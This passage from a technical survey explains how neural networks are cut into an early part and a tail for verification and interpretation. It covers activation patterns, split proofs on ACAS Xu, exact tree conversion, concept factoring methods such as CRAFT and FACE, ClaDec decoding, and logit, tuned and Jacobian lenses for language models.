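An input pattern fixes the state of some units and of every earlier unit that feeds into them. Once the earlier states are fixed, each unit's weighted sum is a linear function of the input, so each "on" or "off" is one linear inequality. In the toy network, "a on, b off" becomes x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The inputs that satisfy all of a pattern's inequalities form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two inputs in the region stays inside it.

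Convex regions are convenient for solvers, but they often cover very few inputs. For a digit network with ten layers of ten units, Gopinath and colleagues list 22 input patterns. Half of these patterns cover 19 or fewer of the 60,000 training images.

A layer pattern fixes the states of units in one layer and leaves the earlier units free, so it covers a union of convex regions, one for each possible combination of earlier states. In the toy network, for example, the pattern "c on, d off" covers the region where only a is on and part of the region where both a and b are on. In the digit network, the six patterns confined to a single layer each covered between 3,075 and 5,333 training images.

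To find layer patterns, they use a decision tree to propose candidates and a solver to check them:

1. Run many inputs through the network, recording its answer and the state of each unit at the cut.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the answer from the states. Each path from the root to a leaf is a candidate pattern.
3. Discard a candidate if the network gives different answers to the inputs it covers.
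4. Give the remaining candidates to a solver, starting with those that cover the most inputs. The solver either proves that the pattern guarantees the answer or finds a counterexample.
5. After a counterexample, strengthen the pattern by also fixing the units that are in the same state for every covered input. If the proof still fails, fix every unit in the layer to its state for one of those inputs. If that fails too, discard the pattern.

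On the toy network's first layer, step 3 discards "a on, b on", which covers inputs from both classes, and keeps "a on, b off".

For the ACAS Xu network, they used 384,221 inputs, and fitting the trees took about 45 seconds per layer. One pattern at the fifth layer covered 109,417 inputs, or 28%. All of these had the answer "clear of conflict", meaning the drone doesn't need to turn. Their solver, Reluplex, proved a strengthened version of this pattern within five minutes. The first kind of strengthening keeps every covered input in the dataset, but the second can lose many. They needed both and don't report how many inputs the proved version covers.

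They also split the pattern into input patterns and proved 3,600 of those, at an average of one minute each. That adds up to about 60 hours of solver time, compared with five minutes for the single layer pattern.

Coverage was much worse for rarer answers. The tree at the same layer produced 776 patterns for "weak left", which together covered 3,742 inputs, or about five per pattern. Such patterns can explain why the drone flies straight, but they give only a fragmentary account of when it turns.

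A proved pattern can also yield a shorter explanation. Gopinath and colleagues took one input that satisfied a second-layer pattern and dropped its values one at a time, using a solver to check that the remaining values still guaranteed the pattern. They found that the speeds of the two aircraft made no difference at one distance and pair of angles, and experts on the system confirmed this. The three remaining values are a sufficient reason. This greedy search avoids the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem of finding the smallest possible set because it stops when no single remaining value can be dropped.

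### Splitting a proof at the cut

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that every input in region A gets answer B. If there is a suitable pattern at the cut, the proof can have two steps:

1. Every input in A produces the pattern.
2. The pattern guarantees B.

The first step involves only the retained part. The second can serve again in any other proof about the same answer.

In the toy network, let A be the set of inputs with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between −4 and −3. Then x₁ − x₂ is at least 4, so a is on, and x₁ + x₂ is at most −1, so b is off. This step doesn't use the second layer. The pattern "a on, b off" guarantees class 1, so every input in A is in class 1.

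Cutting the network helps because the numbers of cases in the two parts add instead of multiplying. Six layers of 50 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns. If the second step treats the activations at the cut as free values, a cut after the third layer leaves two problems with 2¹⁵⁰ patterns each. Even 2¹⁵⁰ patterns are far too many to check one by one, but solvers can rule out many at once.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three properties of the ACAS Xu network. Each property holds if the network outputs "clear of conflict" throughout a certain region of positions and speeds.

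| Property | Direct proof | With a pattern at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | unfinished after 12 hours | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only the first property is a clean test of the split. With 48 of the layer's 50 units fixed, the solver took five minutes to prove that the pattern guaranteed the answer. It took two more minutes to prove that the region produced the pattern. Fitting trees to all six layers took another 4.5 minutes, so the total saving was smaller than the table suggests, at least for a single proof.

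For the other two properties, the pattern covered only some of the known inputs in the region: 5,276 of 7,618 for property 2 and 256 of 441 for property 3. The researchers therefore used the pattern to divide the region into smaller pieces, which they checked in parallel. The second time in each of these rows is for the slowest job, so the total computing time could have been much longer. Still, they finished a proof that the direct method had not completed in 12 hours.

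All of these times are from 2019, and a newer solver might change both the times and how they compare. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) have since turned the approach into a general tool that can also use the activations' values.

### Skipping the tail when a pattern matches

A reliable pattern can also save time when the network is running. If an input's activations match the pattern, the system can return the answer immediately. Otherwise, it runs the tail. If the pattern has been proved, this shortcut can't change the answer.

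Gopinath and colleagues tested the idea on a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, four of them convolutional. They cut it after the first pooling layer, which has 4,608 units. They could not prove the patterns for a network this large, so they kept those that were right often enough on 5,000 validation images. With a threshold of 98%, running time fell by 22% and accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%.

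That small loss in accuracy means about 70% more mistakes. Given the two accuracies, the shortened system must agree with the full network on between 98.5% and 99.6% of test images. This range overstates the patterns' fidelity, because it includes images that matched none of them and went through the original tail. Cutting after the second pooling layer reduced accuracy less but also saved less time.

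### Verifying only the tail

Even the first half of a split proof may be infeasible for a network that takes camera images. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. It uses an image to compute the next point a car should drive to and the direction the car should face. Such networks can have millions of units. Stating what to prove is also a problem, since nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a set of inequalities on pixels.

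Cheng and colleagues deal with the second problem by training a small additional classifier to recognise the relevant property of the scene from activations in layers close to the output. Their proof covers only the last layers. It shows that the output is acceptable whenever the classifier detects the property, assuming that the activations at the cut stay within certain bounds.

Such a proof can be complete for the tail within the assumed bounds and still not apply to every input. If we cut the toy network after the first hidden layer, the tail outputs class 1 when a > 0.4b. Assume that a is between 2 and 5 and b is between 0 and 4. Then 0.4b is at most 1.6, so the tail always outputs class 1. But the input (4, 3) gives a = 1 and b = 7, which is outside these bounds, and the network puts it in class 2.

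A guarantee for the whole network would also require proving that every relevant image keeps the activations within the bounds. If the bounds come from a set of recorded images, an unusual image could produce activations outside them. A monitor could check for this while the car is driving, since the network computes these activations anyway, but it could only raise an alarm, not guarantee a safe output. The proof also doesn't cover images in which the added classifier fails to recognise a bend in the road, even if all the activations are within their bounds.

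Wide bounds, by contrast, may include combinations of activations that no image produces, and one of these could make the proof fail even though the network is safe.

### Merging activation patterns into a few regimes

An exact description of a network has too many regions for a person to read. REALM, the method of Cheng, Na and Li, merges them into between 10 and 150 groups, called regimes, and fits a linear model to each:

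1. Train a student, a new network with a single hidden layer of 256 or 512 ReLU units, to reproduce the original network's outputs. The training also gives some weight to the true labels.
2. Record which hidden units are on for each input, and group inputs with similar patterns into regimes.
3. Fit a linear model in each regime. An input near the edge of a regime gets a weighted average of several models' predictions.
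4. Fit another linear model, the gate, that predicts an input's regime, so that a person can see which features put it there.

REALM removes depth by training a shallow student network to replace the original. It keeps none of the original layers, so it isn't strictly a cut. For images, the student also learns its own convolutional layer, and the linear models use that layer's features instead of pixels.

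These are the results on three tables of data, where the linear model in the fifth column is a single one fitted to all the inputs:

| Task and measure | Original network | Student | REALM | Linear model | Regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hourly bike rentals (error) | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 | 203.5 | 50 |
| California house prices (error) | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 | 0.830 | 150 |
| forest cover type (AUC) | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.937 | 30 |

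Lower is better for the two errors, and higher is better for AUC. The student is nearly as good as the original network on all three tasks, so removing depth reduces performance only slightly here. Most of the drop in performance comes from the later steps, which replace the student's many linear regions with a few regimes. For house prices, the student's 256 units can divide the eight-dimensional input space into as many as 4 × 10¹⁴ regions, while REALM has only 150 regimes.

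On the bike data, the error was lowest (134.7) with 10 regimes and rose as more were added, probably because each linear model then had fewer examples to learn from.

Cheng, Na and Li compare REALM's predictions with the true values, but they do not report its fidelity to the original network or its running time. They also fit the linear models mainly to the true values, which does little to make REALM reproduce the original network's mistakes.

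The main version of REALM isn't small either. To assign a house to a regime, it compares the student's 256 units with the centre of each of the 150 regimes, which takes 38,400 stored numbers. The original network has only about 18,800 weights and biases. A variant that assigns regimes with the gate instead needs only 1,350 numbers for the gate and 1,350 for the linear models for house prices. Across six datasets, it performed at most 1.6% worse than the main version. This variant is much easier to analyse, although proving a fact about it would still not prove that fact about the original network.

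### Converting a network into an exact tree

A ReLU network can also be converted into an exactly equivalent decision tree. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves this for every feedforward ReLU network. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) describes one version, with a linear inequality at each node and a linear function plus a constant at each leaf. For the function |x₁ − x₂|, a single node tests whether x₁ is greater than x₂, and the leaves contain x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁.

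Each hidden unit adds one level to the tree. Monke, Fresz and colleagues report in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) that the number of nodes doubles at each level, so a network with hidden layers of two and three units needs 2⁵ = 32 leaves. The complete tree for an ACAS Xu network would have 2³⁰⁰ leaves, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Many of these branches are impossible, because no input satisfies all of their conditions. Schlüter (2025) developed a method that finds and removes them. For the toy network, this would reduce 16 leaves to six.

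Monke and colleagues build only the branches that training inputs reach, so the tree can't have more leaves than there are training inputs. In tests on three small tabular datasets, including one of iris flower measurements, doubling the number of hidden units made the conversion take two and a half to three times as long. The same doubling made an earlier exact converter take about 500,000 times as long. They estimate by extrapolation that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. VGG-19's convolutional layers have about 1,500 times that many units.

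In the experiments, the tree's outputs matched the network's up to rounding error. But a new input can produce an activation pattern that no training input had, and the tree has no branch for that pattern until someone adds one. Proving a property for every input in a region therefore requires first showing that the tree includes every pattern that can occur there, which brings back the original counting problem.

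Monke and colleagues acknowledge that even an exact tree may be too complex to understand directly, since each test can involve every input feature. They summarise each leaf by multiplying every input value by its coefficient in the leaf's linear function, which gives that feature's exact contribution to the output. This works well for a table with a few named columns. But if the tree replaces only the tail of an image network, the features are activations, and their contributions mean little until someone works out what the activations represent.

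## Turning activation maps into something a person can read

Even a short rule, such as "if activation 4,071 is above 0.6, the class is school bus", is no use to someone who doesn't know what makes activation 4,071 high. For *ERIC*, a person had to name the kernels. The heat maps that Lam and colleagues made from hyperplanes show where in a photograph the evidence lies, but not what it is. Other researchers have tried sorting activations into clusters, splitting them into a few parts, or turning them back into pictures. All three discard some of the information in the activations, possibly including some that the tail needs.

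### Grouping activations into clusters

Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, built a surrogate from clusters at four layers of a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10. They did the following at each layer:

1. Train an encoder that compresses the activations (16,384 numbers at the first two layers) to 20 numbers.
2. Find 15 cluster centres among the compressed activations, adjusting the encoder at the same time.
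3. Record how common each class is in each cluster, using the training images.

For a new image, the encoder gives a probability of belonging to each cluster, and the surrogate computes

p(class | image) = Σₖ p(class | cluster k) × p(cluster k | image)

For example, suppose an image has a 0.8 probability of belonging to a cluster that is 90% horses and a 0.2 probability of belonging to one that is 30% horses. Its probability of being a horse is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The full surrogate averages the predictions from the four layers.

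On test images, the surrogate agreed with the network 92.3% of the time. The network was right on 86.9% of them and the surrogate on 84.5%. They can't both have been right on more than 84.5%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 7.8% of the images, which is about 60% of the network's mistakes. This suggests that the clusters follow the network's predictions and not just the true classes, although almost any classifier might misclassify some of those images.

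The method did much worse on CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broad ones. The network was right on 59% of images and the surrogate on 51%, and the two agreed on 61%. Liu and Arık report fidelity only for the combined layers, so the last layer may account for most of it.

To interpret a cluster, a person looks at the training images nearest its centre. Clusters at the first layer mostly reflect colour and outline, and one contains both a cat and a frog in similar greyish greens. Clusters at the last layer can be narrower than a class, for example grouping horses whose bodies face the same way. Clustering discards any differences between images with the same cluster probabilities.

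Liu and Arık also tested whether people agree with the surrogate about which images are similar. Eighteen participants completed 316 trials in total. In each trial, one participant saw a CIFAR-100 test image and 12 training images, three from each of four sources, and picked the training image most like the test image.

| Source of the training images | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| most similar by the clustering method | 130 |
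| same narrow class as the test image | 117 |
| most similar by the network's final activations | 56 |
| same broad class as the network's prediction | 13 |

The gap between the top two could easily be chance, but the clustering method clearly beat the final activations. It did so partly because it also compares early layers, which respond to the colours and outlines people notice first. The result doesn't show that those similarities affect the network's answer.

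### Encoding the route through the layers

*YASENN* (Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2018) groups inputs by what happens to them across all the layers. It fits a small decision tree to each layer. The first tree predicts the network's raw class scores from the input. The second uses the first layer's activations to predict the first tree's error, and each later tree predicts the remaining error in the same way, a procedure called boosting. An input ends up in one leaf of each tree, and the sequence of leaf numbers, such as (2, 1, 4), is its code.

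Each layer has its own tree because a single tree with access to every activation might use only those from the last layers, which are closest to the output.

A second model, the inspector, describes the inputs that share a code. Zharov and colleagues tried this on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative from the words they contain. The three trees had two, two and four leaves, which gave 16 codes. Two of the codes led to a confident "positive", and the trees agreed with the network on 100% and 94% of the training reviews with those codes, respectively. The inspector, a logistic regression on the words, found that reviews with the first code tended to contain words of praise, while reviews with the second mostly just lacked negative words. The network may therefore classify a review as positive just because it lacks negative words, which an explanation based only on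 the final answer would miss.

However, the inspector only finds words that distinguish one group of reviews from the rest. Some of these words may only occur alongside the ones that affect the network. Zharov and colleagues also don't report an overall fidelity score. They acknowledge that the number of possible codes multiplies with depth, as merged rules do in DeepRED, although most would never occur.

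### Splitting activation maps into parts

A photograph of a dog on grass contains fur, a nose and grass, so it may be more natural to describe its activations as a sum of parts than to assign them to a cluster. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, do this by factoring the activation maps:

V = S·P + U

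Each row of V holds the activations of every channel at one position in one image. Each row of P is a part, a fixed mixture of channels, and S holds how strongly each part is present at each position. The method chooses S and P to minimize the remainder U, while keeping all entries of S and P nonnegative.

Suppose there are three channels and two parts, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). A position with activations (2, 4, 0) contains twice the first part and none of the second. A position with (1, 3, 1) contains one of each. Because no part or score is negative, one part cannot cancel another. To see what a part represents, a person looks at the images and regions where its score in S is highest.

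The original tail then runs on S·P instead of V, so any change in the output is due to the loss of U. If the cut comes after the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, the tail only averages each map and applies a linear layer with weights W and constant b. A class score is then

mean(S)·P·W + mean(U)·W + b

The product P·W gives each part a fixed weight, and the middle term is the error from leaving out U. At an earlier cut, a part's weight can vary from image to image, so Zhang and colleagues could only estimate its average. They chose the last stage for this reason and measured fidelity only there.

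They tried between 5 and 50 parts per class, on 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 species of birds. Fidelity rose with the number of parts. With 30 or more, classifying images from the reconstructed activations lowered accuracy by 2% to 5%. But they fitted the parts separately for each class and considered only the top five classes as possible answers, which makes the task easier. Thirty parts for each of 1,000 classes would come to 30,000 parts, so the method can explain one class at a time but doesn't give a compact description of the tail.

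Zhang and colleagues compared non-negative factoring with clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most and allows negative numbers. PCA had the highest fidelity, factoring came close, and clustering was worst. They then showed 157 people an image with one part highlighted and asked which of five sets of example images matched it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

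| Network and images | Factoring | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The method with the best fidelity was therefore the hardest to read. Factoring was significantly better than PCA in all three cases, but significantly better than clustering only for Inception-V3. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) combines such parts with a decision tree, so a person can look up what each test in the tree refers to.

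*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) factors the activations of image crops into parts, using crops from every image that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies. If a part is hard to understand, the method takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factors them again at an earlier layer. This helps because late layers can merge several visual themes into one. In a test of this step, 73 people tried to find the odd one out among five crops. For people without machine-learning experience, accuracy rose from 61% with the original parts to 67% with the finer ones. For experts it rose from 70% to 75%, which was not statistically significant.

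### Whether the parts preserve the answer

A small remainder U doesn't guarantee that the tail gives the same answer, because the tail may be very sensitive to what is missing. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found clear cases of this in *FACE*, where they ran the tail of a ResNet-34 on reconstructed activations for images that the full network classified correctly. With the parts from *CRAFT*, accuracy on the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%.

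Their remedy is to include the tail's output h in the fitting:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ·KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

In this notation, A holds the activations, the rows of Wᵀ are the parts, and U holds their strengths (not the remainder, as above). The KL divergence measures how far the class probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and λ sets how much that counts. These are the results for ResNet-34 on ImageNet with 25 parts:

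| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| *CRAFT* | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| *FACE* | 0.497 | 0.220 |

The method with the most accurate reconstruction changed the network's output the most. *FACE* kept the network's top answer for every class in the "train" comparison, but its KL divergence was only slightly lower than *CRAFT*'s. The difference was larger on MobileNetV2, a smaller network, where *FACE* had a divergence of 0.221 and *CRAFT* 0.400.

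Bhusal and colleagues also guarantee that the absolute changes in the class probabilities add up to at most √(2·KL). For a divergence of 0.220, this limit is 0.66, so up to a third of the total probability could still move between classes. On a task with only four classes, the divergence was 0.021, so the limit is about 0.2 and at most a tenth of the probability could move.

Scores on tests that delete or restore the most important parts improved sharply as the number of parts rose from 5 to 25, then levelled off. A very large λ made these scores worse on ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people find the new parts as easy to understand, and a part fitted to match the tail could well be harder to name.

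The factoring has no unique solution, so a different random start can produce different parts. *CPG-PAD* (2026), which looks for signs of fake faces in photographs, compared 15 parts across three random starts. The average similarity was 97.1% for the five best-matched parts and 84.4% for all 15, compared with 5.5% for a random baseline. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a median agreement of 0.84 over 8,100 parts from many networks, but individual parts ranged from 0.23 to 0.995. Most parts are therefore fairly stable, but it is worth repeating the factoring to check that a part reappears before naming it.

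### Decoding activations into pictures

Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, turn the activations back into an image instead of naming parts. Their method, ClaDec, freezes the retained part and trains a decoder network to reconstruct the input from the activations at the cut. Details that the activations no longer contain should come out blurred or replaced by something typical of the class.

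But decoders also blur images by themselves. Schneider and Vlachos therefore compare ClaDec's reconstructions with those of a plain autoencoder that has the same architecture but whose encoder is trained only for reconstruction. If a stripe is missing from both reconstructions, the decoder may have lost it. If it is missing only from ClaDec's, the classifier probably discarded it.

For example, handbags in ClaDec's reconstructions lose their original shades of grey and take on standard shapes, while the autoencoder's reconstructions keep the greys. ClaDec can also show where in the network a mistake develops. For one handwritten 9 that the network misclassified as a 7, the loop was slightly open in the reconstruction from the third-to-last layer and more open in the one from the next layer, and the reconstruction from the last layer looked like a 7.

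The decoder's training loss is

(1 − α) · Σᵢ(Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ)² + α · Loss(C(X̂), Y)

Here X is the original image, X̂ the reconstruction, C the classifier and Y the true label. With α = 0, the decoder only tries to reproduce the image. With α = 1, it only tries to produce something that the classifier will label correctly. Schneider and Vlachos use the reconstruction error as a stand-in for readability. For fidelity, they train a new classifier on the reconstructions and measure its accuracy. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, give these results for the last convolutional layer:

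| α | Error, VGG | New classifier, VGG | Error, ResNet | New classifier, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2% | 12.2 | 89.8% |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1% | 13.3 | 90.9% |
| 0.99 | – | – | 19.0 | 91.1% |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3% | 34.5 | 91.1% |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3% | 416.5 | 91.2% |

(The 2020 paper prints the VGG results with the values of α reversed.)

Raising α to 0.9 gives most of the gain in accuracy and increases reconstruction error by about 10%. At α = 1, people can't recognise the images at all, and the new classifier is hardly more accurate than at 0.9.

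But this accuracy doesn't measure agreement with the original network. The second term of the loss also uses the true label, so it pushes the picture towards the right class even when the network predicted the wrong one. Using the network's own prediction for Y would fix that.

The layer matters more than α. For a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-100, with α = 0, the reconstructions compare as follows:

| Layer decoded | Error, ClaDec | Error, autoencoder | New classifier, ClaDec | New classifier, autoencoder |
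|---|---|---|---|---|
| last | 0.185 | 0.071 | 38.9% | 50.8% |
| second to last | 0.057 | 0.002 | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| third to last | 0.014 | 0.001 | 60.1% | 58.3% |
| fourth to last | 0.015 | 0.002 | 60.7% | 59.2% |
| fifth to last | 0.003 | 0.005 | 60.4% | 60.5% |

At the second-to-last layer, ClaDec's images are much less like the originals but better for training a classifier, which suggests that the network has kept mainly the information useful for classification. At the earliest layer in the table, almost nothing is missing, so the images reveal little about the network's decisions. The last layer has only one number per class, so the decoder has to fill in nearly everything else.

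Fifty-nine people, most of them unfamiliar with deep learning, compared original images with ClaDec's reconstructions. About 98% of their 295 descriptions were valid, and participants mentioned shape most often. But the instructions had suggested looking for shape, texture and grey tone, and participants only had to describe visible differences, not predict what the network would do.

### Whether the network uses what people see

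In all three approaches, a person looks at some pictures and decides what they have in common, but the network may be responding to something else. For example, *FACE* reports that three ways of factoring the same ResNet-34 produced three different top parts for the class "gray hair". *CRAFT* highlighted the hair, the method of Zhang and colleagues the forehead, and *FACE* facial features. Someone who saw only the *CRAFT* result would have had no reason to doubt that the network was responding to hair.

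One test is to change a part's strength and run the tail. Fel and colleagues multiply each part's strength by its own random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and record the class score Y. The importance of part i is its total Sobol index:

E[Var(Y | every multiplier except the i-th)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variation in Y that would remain if only part i could vary. If Y = 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the two multipliers, the first part has an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1. A part that looks meaningful but has no effect on the tail gets an index of zero. When Fel and colleagues deleted parts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with this ranking than with an earlier one based on gradients.

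The test shows that the tail uses a part, but not that the person has named it correctly. A part called "fur" could respond to a brown texture or to the grass around the animal. Checking the name requires changing the photographs themselves, for example by altering only the fur.

ClaDec's reconstructions have a similar weakness. When the activations indicate a handbag, the decoder may add a handle because most handbags have one, even if the activations contain no information about handles. Even reconstructions from an untrained network's activations were good enough to train a new classifier to 85% accuracy.

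Schneider and Vlachos checked the pictures by covering a square of the input at each of 16 positions and finding where this changed the reconstruction most and least. When they used reconstructions from the last layer of a ResNet on CIFAR-100, the network was 37.7% accurate with the most sensitive square covered and 52.0% accurate with the least sensitive one covered. Early reconstructions copy the background as faithfully as the object, and those from the fifth-to-last layer gave no useful indication of which areas mattered, with accuracies of 46.6% and 45.3%.

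People's own confidence is not a reliable check either. In a second study by Liu and Arık, 16 people rated their trust in a network that detects faulty magnetic tiles. Average trust was 2.59 out of 5 when they saw random training images as evidence, 3.67 when they saw images the surrogate considered similar, and 3.91 when similar images whose label contradicted the prediction were also removed. The difference between 3.67 and 3.91 is within the margin of error, but removing contradictory images would make a wrong prediction look better supported too.

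A better test is whether people can predict the network's answers on new images, without seeing explanations for those images. Fel and colleagues ran it on three tasks, with these average accuracies over three sessions:

| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM | *CRAFT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| husky or wolf, with a biased network | 61.6% | 82.5% | 94.5% |
| types of leaf | 75.2% | 82.6% | 86.1% |
| red fox or kit fox | 59.9% | 53.7% | 52.2% |

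*CRAFT* helped a great deal on the first task and somewhat on the second. On the foxes, where the aim was to understand the network's more complex mistakes, people who had studied the parts did little better than guessing. They did worse than people given no explanation, which may be chance because the group had only 22 people, but there is no sign that the parts helped.

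## Cutting language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are easier to cut than image networks because the model's last step can serve as the readout. Researchers can therefore compare the prediction after each layer with the final one.

### One running vector per token

For every token in the text, a transformer keeps a vector of fixed length, called the residual stream. In the largest version of GPT-2, it has 1,600 numbers. Layer ℓ computes an update and adds it to the vector:

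hℓ₊₁ = hℓ + Fℓ(hℓ)

The update also depends, through attention, on the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Because the vector has the same length throughout, W can be applied after any layer. A cut between layers also comes after an addition, so no skip connection bypasses it, unlike a cut inside a ResNet block. But the tail can still add information from earlier tokens, so a readout that takes only the latest token's vector lacks what later layers would have added from them.

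For a cut after layer ℓ, the model's exact output is

scores = W · norm(hℓ + the sum of all later updates)

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, simply leaves out the later updates:

logit lens scores = W · norm(hℓ)

The logit lens needs no training, but its reliability varies between models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. On a sample passage, it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

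It is also biased. Its average probabilities over many positions in a text differed from GPT-Neo-2.7B's own averages by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure was only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes.

One cause is that layers don't all store information in the same directions. Suppose the vector has two numbers, and W takes the score for "cat" from the first and the score for "dog" from the second. If a middle layer keeps its evidence for "cat" in the second number, and a later layer swaps the two, the logit lens will give "dog" at the middle layer. Swapping the numbers before applying W would fix this.

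The tuned lens learns such a correction for each layer, in the form of a matrix Aℓ and a constant vector bℓ:

tuned lens scores = W · norm(Aℓhℓ + bℓ)

Belrose and colleagues keep the model frozen and choose Aℓ and bℓ to minimise the average of

KL(full model's probabilities ‖ tuned lens's probabilities)

This loss doesn't depend on the true next token, so if the model wrongly predicts "dog", the lens gets a lower loss for predicting "dog" too. The retained layers and the lens therefore form a surrogate for the full model, whereas Alain and Bengio trained their linear classifiers to predict the true label. Reusing W also keeps the correction small. For the largest GPT-2, Aℓ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix for each layer would have about 80 million.

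The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better on every model tested, up to 20 billion parameters. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. In the middle layers, though, even a trained lens often fails. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (July 2026) reports mid-layer decoding accuracy of 5% to 8% for the logit lens and 30% to 36% for a learned one. The learned lens made little difference in the deep layers, where the logit lens already worked.

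### Lenses that look for intermediate steps

No later lens matches the model's output better than the tuned lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers compared three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the tuned lens agreed most closely with the output at every depth. But they were more interested in the steps that lead to an answer, so they developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to study those steps.

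The J-lens asks how a small change in the vector at layer ℓ would affect the final vector, on average over 1,000 passages:

Jℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hℓ

J-lens probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jℓhℓ))

The averaged derivative includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, explains that a lens fitted to the output gives different results because it also picks up conclusions that later layers usually compute from the vector. The averaged derivative mostly leaves these out.

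Suppose a number u in the vector is 1 on the 1% of prompts that involve Mars and 0 on all others. The later layers pass u on unchanged as the final score for "Mars", and one of them also computes ReLU(10u − 5) as the score for "red". On a Mars prompt, such as "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", the final scores are 1 for "Mars" and 5 for "red".

A line fitted to these final scores gives 5u for "red", which is right on every prompt. The derivative of the "red" score is 10 on Mars prompts and 0 on the rest, so its average is only 0.1. On a Mars prompt, the fitted lens therefore ranks "red" first and the J-lens ranks "Mars" first. The fitted lens gives the correct output but doesn't show that the later layer hasn't yet computed the colour.

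The Anthropic experiments found this pattern in a real model. On six kinds of prompt with an unstated intermediate concept, the J-lens was the best of the three lenses at recovering the concept, and the tuned lens was the worst. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. Yet the J-lens was the worst at predicting the model's next token, and its KL divergence was higher than the logit lens's through most of the network. A lens that predicts the output better can therefore be worse at showing how the model reached it.

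The outside reviewer expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there, and attributes most of its measured advantage over the logit lens to the inclusion of later tokens. *J-Lens*, by a self-described beginner, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at ranking the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one.

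That part of the result agrees with Anthropic's own comparison. More seriously, the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places further ahead, which it should be good at. However, the lens was fitted on at most 150 passages, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

J-lens readouts were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. *R-Lens*, a later modification, changes how the derivatives pass back through the layers so that fewer errors build up. On the word "sushi" in "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it gives "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. It did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size.

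### How much the late layers change the answer

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung et al., 2025) used the tuned lens to follow next-token predictions on Wikipedia text through the layers of four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after layer 1, but only about 33% after the last layer. About 80% of these early predictions had changed by the last layer, and the result for Llama 3 8B was similar. Early predictions of tokens outside the 1,000 most common almost always changed. A surrogate cut after layer 1 would therefore usually predict a different token from the full model.

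Gupta and colleagues conclude that the early layers make statistical guesses that later layers refine, but some of the guessing may come from the lens. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic researchers found that the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and that the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b. Since b is the same for every input, and the best guess that ignores the input is a common token, the lens may produce such guesses itself. Gupta and colleagues ran checks on their lens and studied different models, so this doesn't refute their account, but it makes the layer-1 results weak evidence about what the model itself computes there.

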